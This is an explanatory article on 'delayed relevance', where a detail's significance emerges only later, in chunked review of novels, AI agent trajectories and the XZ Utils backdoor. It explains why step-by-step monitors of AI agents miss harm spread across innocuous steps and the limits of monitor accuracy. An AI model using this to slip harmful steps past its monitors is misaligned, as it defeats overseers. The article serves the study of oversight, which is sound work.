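# Delayed relevance in oversight that inspects work in pieces

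## What delayed relevance is and why review in pieces is exposed to it

Delayed relevance occurs in the oversight of long work when an action or a fact looks unimportant to the reviewer who sees it, and its significance becomes clear only from something that comes later. By then the reviewer has usually approved that part and moved on. An editor who reviews a novel a few chapters at a time and a safety team that checks an AI system's records day by day can both run into this problem. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) described it in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, after training a model to summarise novels section by section. The best-known case in software is probably the backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library.

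AI researchers treat the problem as part of scalable oversight, a term with two current meanings, both of which Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. These definitions address shortages of time and understanding, respectively, but delayed relevance can affect a reviewer who has enough of both. An expert who spends a whole afternoon on one page will still approve a sentence whose importance depends on a page that nobody has written yet.

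A common answer to both shortages is task decomposition, which means splitting a task that is too large to judge into smaller tasks whose answers help to judge the whole. For a text or a record, the simplest way is to cut it into chunks small enough for one reviewer to handle. In chunked review, a reviewer judges or summarises each chunk separately, and a person or program then combines the results. Wu and colleagues point out that this method assumes people or models can do the parts independently of one another. That assumption fails in cases of delayed relevance, where something in one chunk matters because of what appears in a later one.

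### Why reviewers cut long work into pieces

People review work in pieces because their time and attention are limited. AI models are also limited by their context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. A larger window may not be enough, because a model can take in the whole record and still judge it badly. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, mention a finding from earlier that year that automated reviewers often do better when they see less.

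The work under review now also includes work done by AI agents. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly reads the conversation so far, writes text or calls a tool, and receives any tool output. A trajectory is the full ordered record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. A monitor is a separate model or program that reads an agent's activity and flags what looks harmful. Some monitors receive one step at a time, others receive everything up to the current step, and others receive only the finished trajectory.

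Agents produce a lot of work that somebody has to check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, and in the second quarter of that year the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude generates it.

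Open-source projects give some idea of what this does to reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues studied AI-related code repositories from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the second quarter of 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, which is nearly three times as much. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the 2024 rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Yet for changes without detected AI use, the share that received a formal human review stayed at about 80%. So reviewers still turned up, and wrote less about each line. (Comments are a rough proxy for attention, since a careful reader may have nothing to say.)

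One natural response is to make the pieces smaller. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request (a proposed code change) when one touches more than five unrelated files or when they cannot state its purpose in a sentence. This is good advice for catching errors within a single change, but it also creates more boundaries between pieces, and at any boundary a detail can end up separated from the information that shows why it matters.

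Another response is to examine only some of the work closely. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the oversight of agents as a problem of allocating attention, because nobody can present a long sequence of decisions in full. The interface has to summarise, and the supervisor decides which agents and which behaviour deserve scrutiny. The supervisor bases that decision on how things look at the time, when a step with delayed relevance looks unimportant.

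### Context elsewhere, accumulation, and facts still to come

Significance can arrive late for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest case, the context that gives a detail its meaning already exists but lies outside the piece under review. In an example from GitHub, an agent adds a small helper function and the change looks clean, but the repository already has a function that does the same job. Later agents may find the duplicate and copy it. A reviewer who reads only the change cannot know that it duplicates existing code, but a quick search of the repository would show it.

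A search does not help much with accumulation, where each piece holds too little to report and only the sum matters. A passenger can't judge a railway by one late train but can learn a good deal from forty in two months. A reviewer who reports on each day separately will leave out each delay as too minor to mention, and whoever combines the reports will conclude that the trains are fine. The reviewer needs some way to carry small observations forward before they seem important.

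Agents can do harm through a series of steps that each look legitimate. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built *AgentHazard*, a set of 2,653 test cases for agents that operate computers, around such sequences. Pramod and colleagues formally describe a similar pattern in a user's requests to an agent, in which no single request is enough to reach the harmful goal but the whole set is. A reviewer could therefore judge every request correctly on its own and still misjudge the conversation.

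Combining good answers can go wrong for other reasons too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers safety assessments that draw on many research results. Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, the assessment may be badly overconfident because the assessor has treated the results as independent when they share assumptions. The assessor then counts the same evidence several times, whereas in accumulation the evidence is never counted.

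The hardest case is when the event that gives an action its meaning has not happened yet. Suppose that in chapter two of a mystery story, the housekeeper mentions that the hall clock has been sent away for repair. In chapter twenty, a guest swears to having heard it strike eleven on the night of the murder. The housekeeper's remark now matters because it shows that the guest cannot have heard the clock. Someone with the finished book can turn back to chapter two and find the remark. For this reader, the context already exists, and the problem is just to look in the right place.

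Now suppose the story comes out as a weekly serial, and a reviewer has to approve each instalment on the day it appears. In week two, chapter twenty doesn't exist yet, and the author may not have thought of it. Rereading the instalment more slowly or giving it to a cleverer colleague won't help, because nothing on the page makes the clock more important than the umbrella stand.

Rereading is also possible only if somebody kept the text. If only a summary of chapter two survives, such as "the guests arrive and have dinner", a reader who reaches chapter twenty can't go back and find the clock.

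A live monitor has to judge each step without seeing the later ones. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that decides, before each of an agent's actions, whether to allow it. The monitor receives the task, the access rules, a limited view of the earlier steps and the proposed action. Each unsafe trajectory in the training data is marked with the first step at which the risk is observable from the record so far, and the last step at which an intervention would still prevent the harm. A monitor can do something useful between these two points. The scheme assumes that the risk becomes observable no later than the last preventable step, which is reasonable for training, since there is no point in teaching a monitor to act when it is too late. But this leaves out the worst form of delayed relevance, in which the early step's significance becomes clear only after the harm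 is done.

Delayed relevance can arise without anyone planning it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes how a small mistake early in an agent's run, such as a wrong update to its stored information, can spread through later stages and become visible only many steps afterwards. A reviewer who asks only whether the early step looks malicious will correctly conclude that it doesn't.

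### Missed signals and missing records

Two other failures of review are easy to mistake for delayed relevance after an incident, partly because the early step looks much worse once people know the outcome.

In delayed relevance, the reviewer sees a detail whose significance becomes clear only after a later event. This differs from missing something that was already suspicious, as when a reviewer approves a code change that switches off a security test. It also differs from never seeing the relevant material. A monitor that receives an agent's messages but not its tool calls, for example, cannot judge a tool call.

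Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, offers a way to make part of this distinction precise. Take two kinds of record, clean ones and ones that contain a violation, and write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the probability distributions of what the monitor receives in each case. The total variation distance between them, TV, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. A monitor's balanced accuracy, BA, is the average of the share of violations that it catches and the share of clean records that it approves. Then for any monitor, however capable,

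$$\mathrm{BA} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

At TV = 0 the ceiling is 50%, which is chance. The gap between a monitor's score and its ceiling is signal that the monitor received but did not use.

Xu tested this on an assistant that sometimes gives a customer another customer's data. When the wrong value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, TV was 1 and a 20-line code check scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%. They were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 or older, so the scores are no guide to current monitors, but the pattern is still informative. Telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. When the wrong value looked just like a right one, so that TV was 0, the same advice left them at chance. Telling them to imagine the second run of the system that would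 have exposed the leak also left them at chance, with a score of 50.4%, and the run they imagined matched the real one 1.2% of the time.

Xu's experiments concern leaks between customers, but the bound holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to long records. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of chunks from records that turn out harmless and $P_1$ the distribution of chunks from records that turn out harmful. If a chunk's significance comes entirely from later events, the two distributions are the same and no reviewer of that chunk can do better than chance. Better instructions or a stronger model help only if the chunk contains a signal that the reviewer missed. Real cases will often lie in between, with an early step that is slightly more common in bad runs than in good ones. If the TV between the two distributions is 0.1, balanced accuracy can be at most 55%.

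### What it costs to flag anything odd

Flagging every step that seems at all unusual, as a precaution, can leave too many flags to sort out later. If a trajectory has 10,000 steps and only one is decisive, a reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,999 harmless steps. If the reviewer also catches the decisive step, someone has to follow up 101 flags to find the one that matters. At five minutes each, that takes more than eight hours for a single record.

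This assumes that the decisive step looks odd. If that step matters only because of what happens later, it looks like the other 9,999, and the reviewer will flag it about as often as any of them, one time in a hundred. The reviewer will then usually raise 100 false alarms and miss the decisive step. To have an even chance of catching it, the reviewer would have to flag half of all the steps, or 5,000.

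Most real trajectories contain no decisive step, so false alarms are worth counting by the record as well as by the step. Pramod and colleagues count a harmless record as a false positive if the monitor flags it anywhere, and they allow this for no more than 10% of harmless records. If errors at different steps were independent, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of steps would flag about 63% of harmless 100-step records and practically all harmless 10,000-step records. To stay within the 10% limit at 10,000 steps, it could wrongly flag only about one step in 95,000. Real errors cluster, which loosens this requirement, but the tolerable error rate per step still falls as records get longer.

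When the monitor works live, a false alarm can also stop legitimate work. Gu and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles personal data to write a report it has permission to write. A monitor that steps in as soon as the data appear blocks the report. Their training scores therefore give the monitor a point for letting the agent continue before the risk becomes observable, and deduct a point for stopping the agent or asking a question. A monitor trained on these scores will let the early step pass, which is the right decision given the information available at that step.

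## Reading a long text chunk by chunk

A finished novel is convenient for studying delayed relevance because the later chapters already exist, so anyone with enough time can check what a reviewer missed. But Wu and colleagues found that a paid reader needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to write the summary. They estimated that readers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the hours needed for 100,000 sample summaries and judgements of shorter passages.

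In 2021, the researchers split the books into chunks because their GPT-3-family models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Current models can take in a whole novel, but the method is still worth following step by step because people use versions of it on other long records. Some developers, for example, use such summaries to monitor how people use AI.

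### Summaries of summaries

A fixed program cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, where possible at chapter breaks or other gaps in the text. The model summarises each chunk in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarises each group. This repeats until one summary of the whole book remains. An average book produced about 200 chunks and 20 second-level summaries, and usually needed two more rounds. Most rounds shrank the text by a factor of five to ten.

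A passage from late in a book makes little sense alone, so the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level, as many as will fit. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for instance, it gets the text of those pages and the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The extra context always comes from earlier in the book, so in the mystery with the missing hall clock, the model that summarises chapter two gets nothing from chapter twenty, where a guest swears the clock struck.

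Human labellers wrote sample summaries and compared pairs of summaries from the model. The researchers trained the model to imitate the samples, then used reinforcement learning to make it produce the kind of summary labellers preferred. The labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which was a page or two of the novel at the lowest level and a set of summaries at higher levels. If the summary of chapter two leaves out the clock, a labeller at the next level can't know that the novel mentioned it and will not object to a summary without it.

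The instructions to labellers probably made this worse. Labellers were to penalise a summary for leaving out important details, but also for including small ones unnecessarily. In chapter two the clock is a small detail, so a conscientious labeller would mark down a summary that kept it. The training also rewarded or penalised each summary separately, so a chunk summary that dropped the decisive clue received no penalty when the summary of the whole book went wrong as a result.

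Wu and colleagues wanted labellers to judge higher-level summaries against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They settled for having labellers judge against the lower-level summaries because the models had short context and checking the book would have meant more work for labellers. The stricter rule would have caught errors that built up between levels. It wouldn't have kept the clock in the lowest-level summaries, because labellers at that level already had the original text and still had no reason to think the clock mattered.

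To test the method, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best model got 6 out of 7 for over 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for over 15%. Summaries by people sometimes got the same scores but were much better on average. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which the researchers attributed to errors accumulating from one step to the next. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Moving the places where the program cut the text also changed the final summary considerably, which is a drawback in a method of review.

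### What the chunks lose

The paper openly states the method's limits, and its examples match the causes of late significance described in the background above.

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The wider chapter makes it clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the local passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. The missing context was in the rest of the chapter, and anyone who read it would have corrected the mistake.

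A slow build-up of love or resentment is an example of accumulation. Wu and colleagues point out that each sign may be too minor for a chapter summary even when the feeling is a main theme of the book. Asking the summariser to be more thorough doesn't help much, because a cold look that belongs to the pattern is no different from one that doesn't, so the summariser would have to keep nearly every cold look.

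The paper uses mystery books as an example of how details can turn out to be important only later. Someone summarising chapter two on its own can't know which details those will be, just as the reviewer of the weekly serial can't, even though the last chapter may be in the same file.

A small experiment in the paper's appendix gives some idea of how much it helps to know what to look for. The researchers took 100 questions about books and film scripts and checked whether the final summaries answered them. Ordinary summaries clearly answered 10. The researchers then ran the whole procedure again for each question, asking the model at every step to answer it or pass on whatever was relevant. This produced 29 correct answers. The texts and the summarising model were the same, so the additional answers were in the texts, and the ordinary summaries had left them out. The researchers marked the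 answers themselves, and some questions came with the wrong book, so the exact numbers don't mean much. The second method requires someone to know the question beforehand and run another pass through the book.

### Merging summaries or updating one

The main alternative to merging is to keep one running summary. The model reads the chunks in order and revises the summary after each one, shortening it whenever it grows too long. Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BOOOOKSCORE*, compared the two methods on 100 recent books averaging 190,000 tokens. They used GPT-4, which could then take in about 8,000 tokens at once, and gave it chunks of 4,096.

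A running summary looks like the better choice for a mystery. When the model reads the guest's mention of the striking clock, it also has a summary of everything so far, and it can notice the contradiction if that summary still mentions the clock. With merging, the summaries of chapters two and twenty may not be combined until near the top of the tree, and both details have to be kept until then.

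The clock also has to survive in the running summary, which is updated many more times. A book of this length has about 47 chunks. Suppose the clock comes up in chunk 5 and the guest speaks in chunk 45. If an apparently trivial detail has a 95% chance of surviving each of the 40 updates in between, it has a 13% chance of surviving them all. Even at 99% per update, the model loses it a third of the time.

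Chang and colleagues hired four annotators to read the summaries without the books, mark every confusing passage and write down the question it raised. They marked 1,193 problems, 840 of them in the running summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Some of this gap arises because the running summaries were longer. Per sentence, they had about 1.7 times as many problems. The researchers sorted the problems into eight types:

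| Problem in the summary | Running summary, per 100 sentences | Merged summaries, per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Person, object or place not properly explained | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event not properly explained | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Missing reason or motive | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump in time or viewpoint | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Repetition | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Detail that adds nothing to the plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
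| Contradiction | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Unclear or faulty wording | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Merging gave more coherent summaries than keeping a running summary, at least with GPT-4 in 2023. The running summaries held more detail, and annotators sometimes preferred them for that reason. When annotators checked each other's work, they agreed with about 80% of the marks.

Coherence is an awkward measure for delayed relevance, however. Suppose a summary keeps the missing clock but drops the guest's lie. An annotator will ask why the clock is there and may count it as irrelevant. If the summary keeps the guest's exposure but drops the clock, the annotator will ask how the detective knew. If it drops both, it still reads well, and an annotator without the book marks no error because they can't tell that anything is missing.

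### Going back to the text

If nobody can tell in advance which details to keep, one remedy is to keep the text and reread it. *MemReread* (Ji, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer a question about a long document by reading it in chunks and updating a short set of notes. It describes a problem nearly identical to delayed relevance, in which the model discards an early fact as noise because the fact connecting it to the question comes later.

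Some earlier systems let the model search its own old notes. This recovers facts that the model wrote down and later overwrote, but not facts it never wrote down. Ji and colleagues built a test in which the only fact with an obvious connection to the question came late in the document, so the earlier evidence looked irrelevant on the first reading. On this test, a model that could search its old notes did worse than one that just read on. They blame the irrelevant material that the searches brought in.

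Their own system finishes the whole document before it rereads any of it. It then checks whether its notes are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it writes a narrower question, rereads the whole document to answer it, and adds the answer to its notes. It can do this up to three times.

The main evaluation used questions that combine several facts from documents of 8,000 to a million tokens. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.4% with rereading, while a model of the same size that read once and kept notes averaged 44.6%. The two also differed in their training, so rereading may not explain the whole gap. A version that used less computation chose which chunks to reread by keyword search, and it averaged 53.1%. A plausible reason for the lower score is that a clue may share few words with the question that makes it relevant.

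All of these models were given the main question at the start. A reviewer who has approved a novel's second chapter, or the second day of an agent's work, doesn't have a question yet. One arises only when something later looks wrong and somebody asks about it.

### Foreshadowing and plot holes

Noticing that a later passage bears on an earlier detail is a separate skill, and Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it fairly directly in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*. They collected 629 pairs of a setup and its payoff from summaries of 148 books. They kept a pair only if a reader could recognise the setup as deliberate foreshadowing in hindsight but not before. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, for example, one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from his hotel, and much later the reader learns that the thief wanted his scent for the hound. Half of the payoffs came more than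 about 13 sentences after the setup, and a tenth came more than 45 sentences after.

A model then received the setup and read each summary one sentence at a time. It had to flag when the payoff arrived and could not revise an earlier decision. GPT-4.1-mini flagged the payoff within three sentences of the correct place in 58.0% of cases. With an explicit record of each setup, the event that would make it matter and the expected payoff, it did so in 69.8%. Most of its errors were false alarms. With the ordinary prompt, it flagged the payoff too early 235 times and too late 17 times. The explicit record cut the early flags to 166. Smaller open models were right in at most 27.3% of cases, even with the record.

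Yun and colleagues made the task easier than a reviewer's in two ways. They told the model which detail to watch, and they used book summaries written by people who knew how each story ended. Those people had already kept the boot and left out thousands of details that led nowhere, whereas a reviewer of the original chapters would have had to watch them all. So the 69.8% applies to a reader who has already got past the step where chunked review usually fails.

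Finding plot holes is a related test, because a fact from the opening may matter only when the ending contradicts it. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, took a fact from the first act of a story and reversed it in the later acts. A system had to decide whether a story contained a contradiction and, if so, identify the conflicting passages. On stories averaging 731 words, the best system scored 0.68, the same as a group of English students. On stories averaging 2,703 words, the best score was 0.53, while a program that always answered "no error" would have scored 0.51. The models were from early 2025 or before, so the scores are dated. The drop is still striking, because even the longer stories would fill only a small part of those models' context windows.

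In the same study, models also summarised 200 fairy tales. The best detector reported contradictions in 31% of the originals and in 45% of the summaries from the model that did best. In one story, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon went from sleeping to chasing the prince without explanation. Some of the 31% are probably false alarms, but the dragon example shows how a summary can introduce a contradiction, which a reviewer who saw only the summary might well blame on the story.

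### Reading the whole text at once

The other remedy is to give the model the whole text at once, which by late 2026 is practical for most novels. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists several models that can take in up to a million tokens, among them Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that reads a finished mystery in one go still has the detail about the clock in its context when it reaches the guest's lie, because no summariser has dropped it. This removes the part of the problem that chunking created, but it doesn't help with the weekly serial, and the model may still miss the connection.

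Qin and colleagues measured what makes that connection hard. They assembled 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and marked the evidence needed for each answer. One of their measures is dispersion, which is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and the last piece of evidence. If the text has $L$ tokens, the evidence has $S$, and the stretch from the start of the first piece to the end of the last has $H$, then

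$$\text{Dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}.$$

In a 100,000-token novel, the clock might appear at token 10,000 and the guest's claim at token 90,000, each in a 20-token sentence. Then $S = 40$, $H = 80{,}020$, and dispersion is 0.80. The evidence for a typical clue like this one makes up only 0.04% of the book but spans 80% of it.

As texts grew longer, scores fell sharply on questions whose evidence was widely scattered but stayed fairly stable when the evidence was all in one area. This held for all four models in the study: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models from the Qwen family. Scores also fell when questions needed more dependent steps of reasoning, and doubling the number of steps went with about the same drop as doubling the length of the text. The study did not include Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so it shows a pattern but not the best that current models can do.

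Ji and colleagues found that the accuracy of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fell steeply as texts got longer when it read everything in one pass. It answered 72.7% of questions correctly at 8,000 tokens, 53.1% at 128,000 and 25.8% at a million. Their small model with rereading was two points behind at 8,000 tokens but got 45.3% at a million. So the advantage of having the whole text in view can disappear when the text is very long.

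Tests on actual novels have found similar results, though most used weaker models. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Lee, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, mostly from 2024, the full text of 16 recent novels and 814 questions. The models had the most trouble with fine details, and their results depended on where in the book the relevant passage was. A clue is usually a fine detail, and its author has good reason to put it where it is easy to miss.

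Fu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Context*, compared several ways to get 30 detective novels into a small model with 9 billion parameters, using 234 multiple-choice questions. The model got 94 right without the book, 108 with only the most recent part of the text, 120 with a compressed version of the whole book, 121 with ordinary search, and 126 with a map of events and relationships. The last three are too close to rank with any confidence. If the comparison shows anything, I think it shows that all the methods added little. With the best one, the model got 32 more questions right than it did without the book.

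Detective stories were a popular test even before models could read whole novels, and they are also used in experiments on debate between AI systems. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles in a 2023 collection of short mysteries. Famous books are a poor test because a model may have seen the solution in training. Gupta (2025) found in *WHODUNIT* that models reliably named the culprit in unaltered texts but did worse after certain changes to the characters' names, especially when the new names were famous. The models may have been relying on memory, or the famous names may have distracted them.

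Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, avoided this by using two new mysteries by professional writers. The stories had only 120 and 134 sentences, a length any of the models could handle. Each model read a complete story, picked out the sentences it considered key clues and named the characters involved in the case. In the second story, 31 of 37 usable runs named the same wrong set of characters. Of two neighbouring sentences, models picked the one that cast suspicion 25 times and never picked the one that cleared it away. Most models fell for the author's misdirection even though they had the whole text in view. This is a pilot with two stories, and its results may not carry over to others.

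### Errors from dependence, length and combining

Cutting a text up loses connections, and leaving it whole can overload the model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, offer a framework for deciding which is worse. They compare the score of a chunked system with the score of a perfect answer, and call the ratio $\rho_{\text{sys}}$. They then split it into three factors:

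$$\rho_{\text{sys}} = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}.$$

The task factor, $\rho_{\text{task}}$, is the share of the perfect score still within reach if every chunk has the best possible output in the required format and the best available combiner puts them together. It falls when chunks depend on each other in ways that the outputs can't carry. The factor $\rho_{\text{agg}}$ is what remains when the real combiner replaces the ideal one, and $\rho_{\text{model}}$ is what remains when the real, imperfect chunk outputs replace the ideal ones. If the loss at each stage is $L = -\log \rho$, the product becomes a sum:

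$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{model}} + L_{\text{agg}}.$$

Suppose the task factor is 0.5 and the other two are each 0.9. The system then reaches about 40% of the perfect score. Flawless chunk summaries and a flawless combiner would raise this only to 50%. Omitting the clock belongs in the task factor because even the best possible summary of chapter two can leave it out, so a better summariser of single chapters won't fix the omission.

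The experiments used texts of 128,000 tokens and models from 2024. In one task, the model had to find a number by its rank in a long list, such as the second smallest. In another, it read a dialogue script in which one character's name was hidden and had to work out who the character was. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, moved in opposite directions on the two tasks:

| Chunk size in tokens | Finding the number | Naming the character |
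|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 64,000 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Whole text | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Chunking helped a great deal in searching a list of numbers, because each part can be searched separately. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, scored 0.55 with chunks, while the stronger GPT-4o scored 0.33 on the whole list. Small chunks removed most of the model's already limited ability to identify a character in a script, which depends on exchanges throughout the text. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference to the character task at either of the two chunk sizes tested. An overlap can restore a sentence or scene that the cut has split, but it can't bring together two remarks from opposite ends of a script.

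Xu and colleagues also prove that, beyond some length, chunking must lose less than reading the whole text, though it may still lose a lot. The proof assumes that the loss from reading the whole text grows faster than in proportion to length and that the loss per chunk stays bounded. The second assumption is doubtful for a mystery, because a longer book may have more connections between distant chapters. Nobody can observe the three losses directly, so the researchers had to infer them from how scores changed with chunk size. A single bad summary is therefore not enough to tell which of the three caused it.

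The number task shows how a system can recover some of the task loss. If each worker reports only the second-smallest number in its chunk, the right answer may be lost, because it could be the smallest number in its chunk. In the researchers' system, a planning model is given the final question before the workers start reading, so it can rewrite their instructions. Each worker then reports its two smallest numbers, and the combiner can find the answer from those. For the summariser of chapter two, the equivalent instruction would be to report any clocks that are out of the house, but nobody has a reason to give that instruction until chapter twenty.

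## Software changes that passed review and proved harmful later

Software is developed in pieces, and somebody has to approve each piece before the next one exists. In an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and suggest improvements, the usual piece is a patch, a proposed change to a few lines or files. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the patch and either sends it back or merges it into the repository, the shared store of the code and its history. Occasionally the maintainer packages the current code as a numbered release. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which combine thousands of projects into an operating system, pass the release on to their users.

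The people who handle a software update each check something different. The maintainer reads the changed lines. A distribution's packager mostly checks whether the new release builds and works with everything else. A company further downstream may notice only that the version number has gone up. Feross Aboukhadijeh, who runs the security company Socket, said in Duo's *Carefully Crafted Campaign Led to XZ Utils Backdoor* that the open-source community's way of vetting such updates is "not very good".

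Reviewers' trust in a contributor carries over from one review to the next. A maintainer who has merged twenty good patches from the same volunteer will read the twenty-first more quickly, and may eventually let the volunteer merge patches without asking. Small projects could hardly survive without this trust. But it means that every good patch both improves the code and adds a little to its author's standing. The reviewer judges the patch by its effect on the code, and the author's standing may not matter until years later.

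### XZ Utils before the attack

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools and a library, liblzma, that other programs use. Lasse Collin designed its file format in the 2000s, with some help, and was still maintaining the project in 2021 as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by Russ Cox, then a researcher at Google, gives a detailed chronology of what happened next.

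On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the XZ Utils project an innocuous patch that added a settings file for text editors. Another patch followed a month later, and then several more, which Russ Cox considers fine even in retrospect. By late April 2022, the maintainer, Lasse Collin, had merged four of the patches.

At this stage, reviewers could see all the code in the patches, and it was harmless, so this part of the failure was due entirely to delayed relevance. The patches mattered later because they had made Jia Tan a familiar and useful contributor. In the terms of Xu's bound, a future attacker's first patches looked the same as an ordinary newcomer's, so even a highly skilled reviewer could not have told them apart.

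Between 27 April and 22 June 2022, another account, under the name Jigar Kumar, posted six complaints about the project's slow pace, according to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*. In May an account named Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised and mentioned that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a bigger role. In June both accounts pressed for a new maintainer. Collin answered that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

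On the mailing list, users appeared impatient with a project that really was slow. Cox thinks the accounts were probably fakes created to push Collin into sharing control, because many of their addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. Someone could have partly checked this in 2022, so some of the missing context was already available. But real users also show up without any history, complain and leave. Each message was merely rude on its own, and only someone who considered them together could have seen a campaign, so this stage involved accumulation as much as delay.

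Control then passed to Jia Tan in small steps. By September 2022 the account was announcing plans for the next release, and in November Collin set up a shared address for bug reports. On 30 December Jia Tan merged changes directly into the repository. Collin made his last release on 11 January 2023, and Jia Tan made the next one on 18 March. Projects often bring in helpers this way, but it meant that Jia Tan could now write, approve and publish a change alone, so outsiders who assumed a second person had read the code were sometimes wrong.

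The clearest example of delayed relevance came on 22 June 2023, when someone using the name Hans Jansen sent two patches that made part of the library faster. Collin reworked the final version himself before Jia Tan merged it, so an experienced maintainer had looked at it closely. Cox says the change could have been an innocent improvement by itself, but the malicious code relied on it eight months later. Its importance was not visible until then, so a more careful reading in June 2023 would probably have led to the same approval. The Jansen name was used for no other contribution to the project and resurfaced only in March 2024, in a request that Debian adopt the malicious release.

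The early patches may not have been part of a plan. Securelist sets out three possibilities: a small team worked on the project for three years, one person did so under several names, or Jia Tan earned the position honestly and was manipulated by others in early 2024. In the third case, there was no bad intention behind the 2021 patches for anyone to detect.

### The malicious releases and their discovery

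On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added most of the malicious code to the repository, in a form that a person can't read as source code. The next day the account published version 5.6.0, with a release package that contained another part of the malicious code that was not in the repository. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that people who downloaded the release got the compromised code, even though someone looking at the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

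Delay explains little about this stage, since the code was harmful when it arrived. A reviewer could have read every readable line in the repository and still missed it, because the decisive material was either unreadable or outside the repository. Cox adds that release packages often include legitimate files that aren't in the repository, so an extra file was not suspicious in itself. The earlier patches still mattered, because they were why people accepted a release from this account.

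A change on 28 February contained a small typing error that left one of the xz program's security features switched off. The record lists Collin as the committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the error. Unlike the previous failures, this was an ordinary missed signal, because a sufficiently attentive reader could have found the error that day.

Within two weeks, on 4 March, Red Hat's distributions began to show errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. The backdoor was causing them, but most people would suspect a bug, and Jia Tan offered what looked like a fix. Version 5.6.1 followed on 9 March. On 25 March the Jansen account asked Debian to take the new version, and other new accounts also said the errors were holding up their work. One Debian contributor didn't like someone other than the package's usual maintainer making such a large update, and asked that maintainer,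 "Are you well?" Debian still updated on 27 March.

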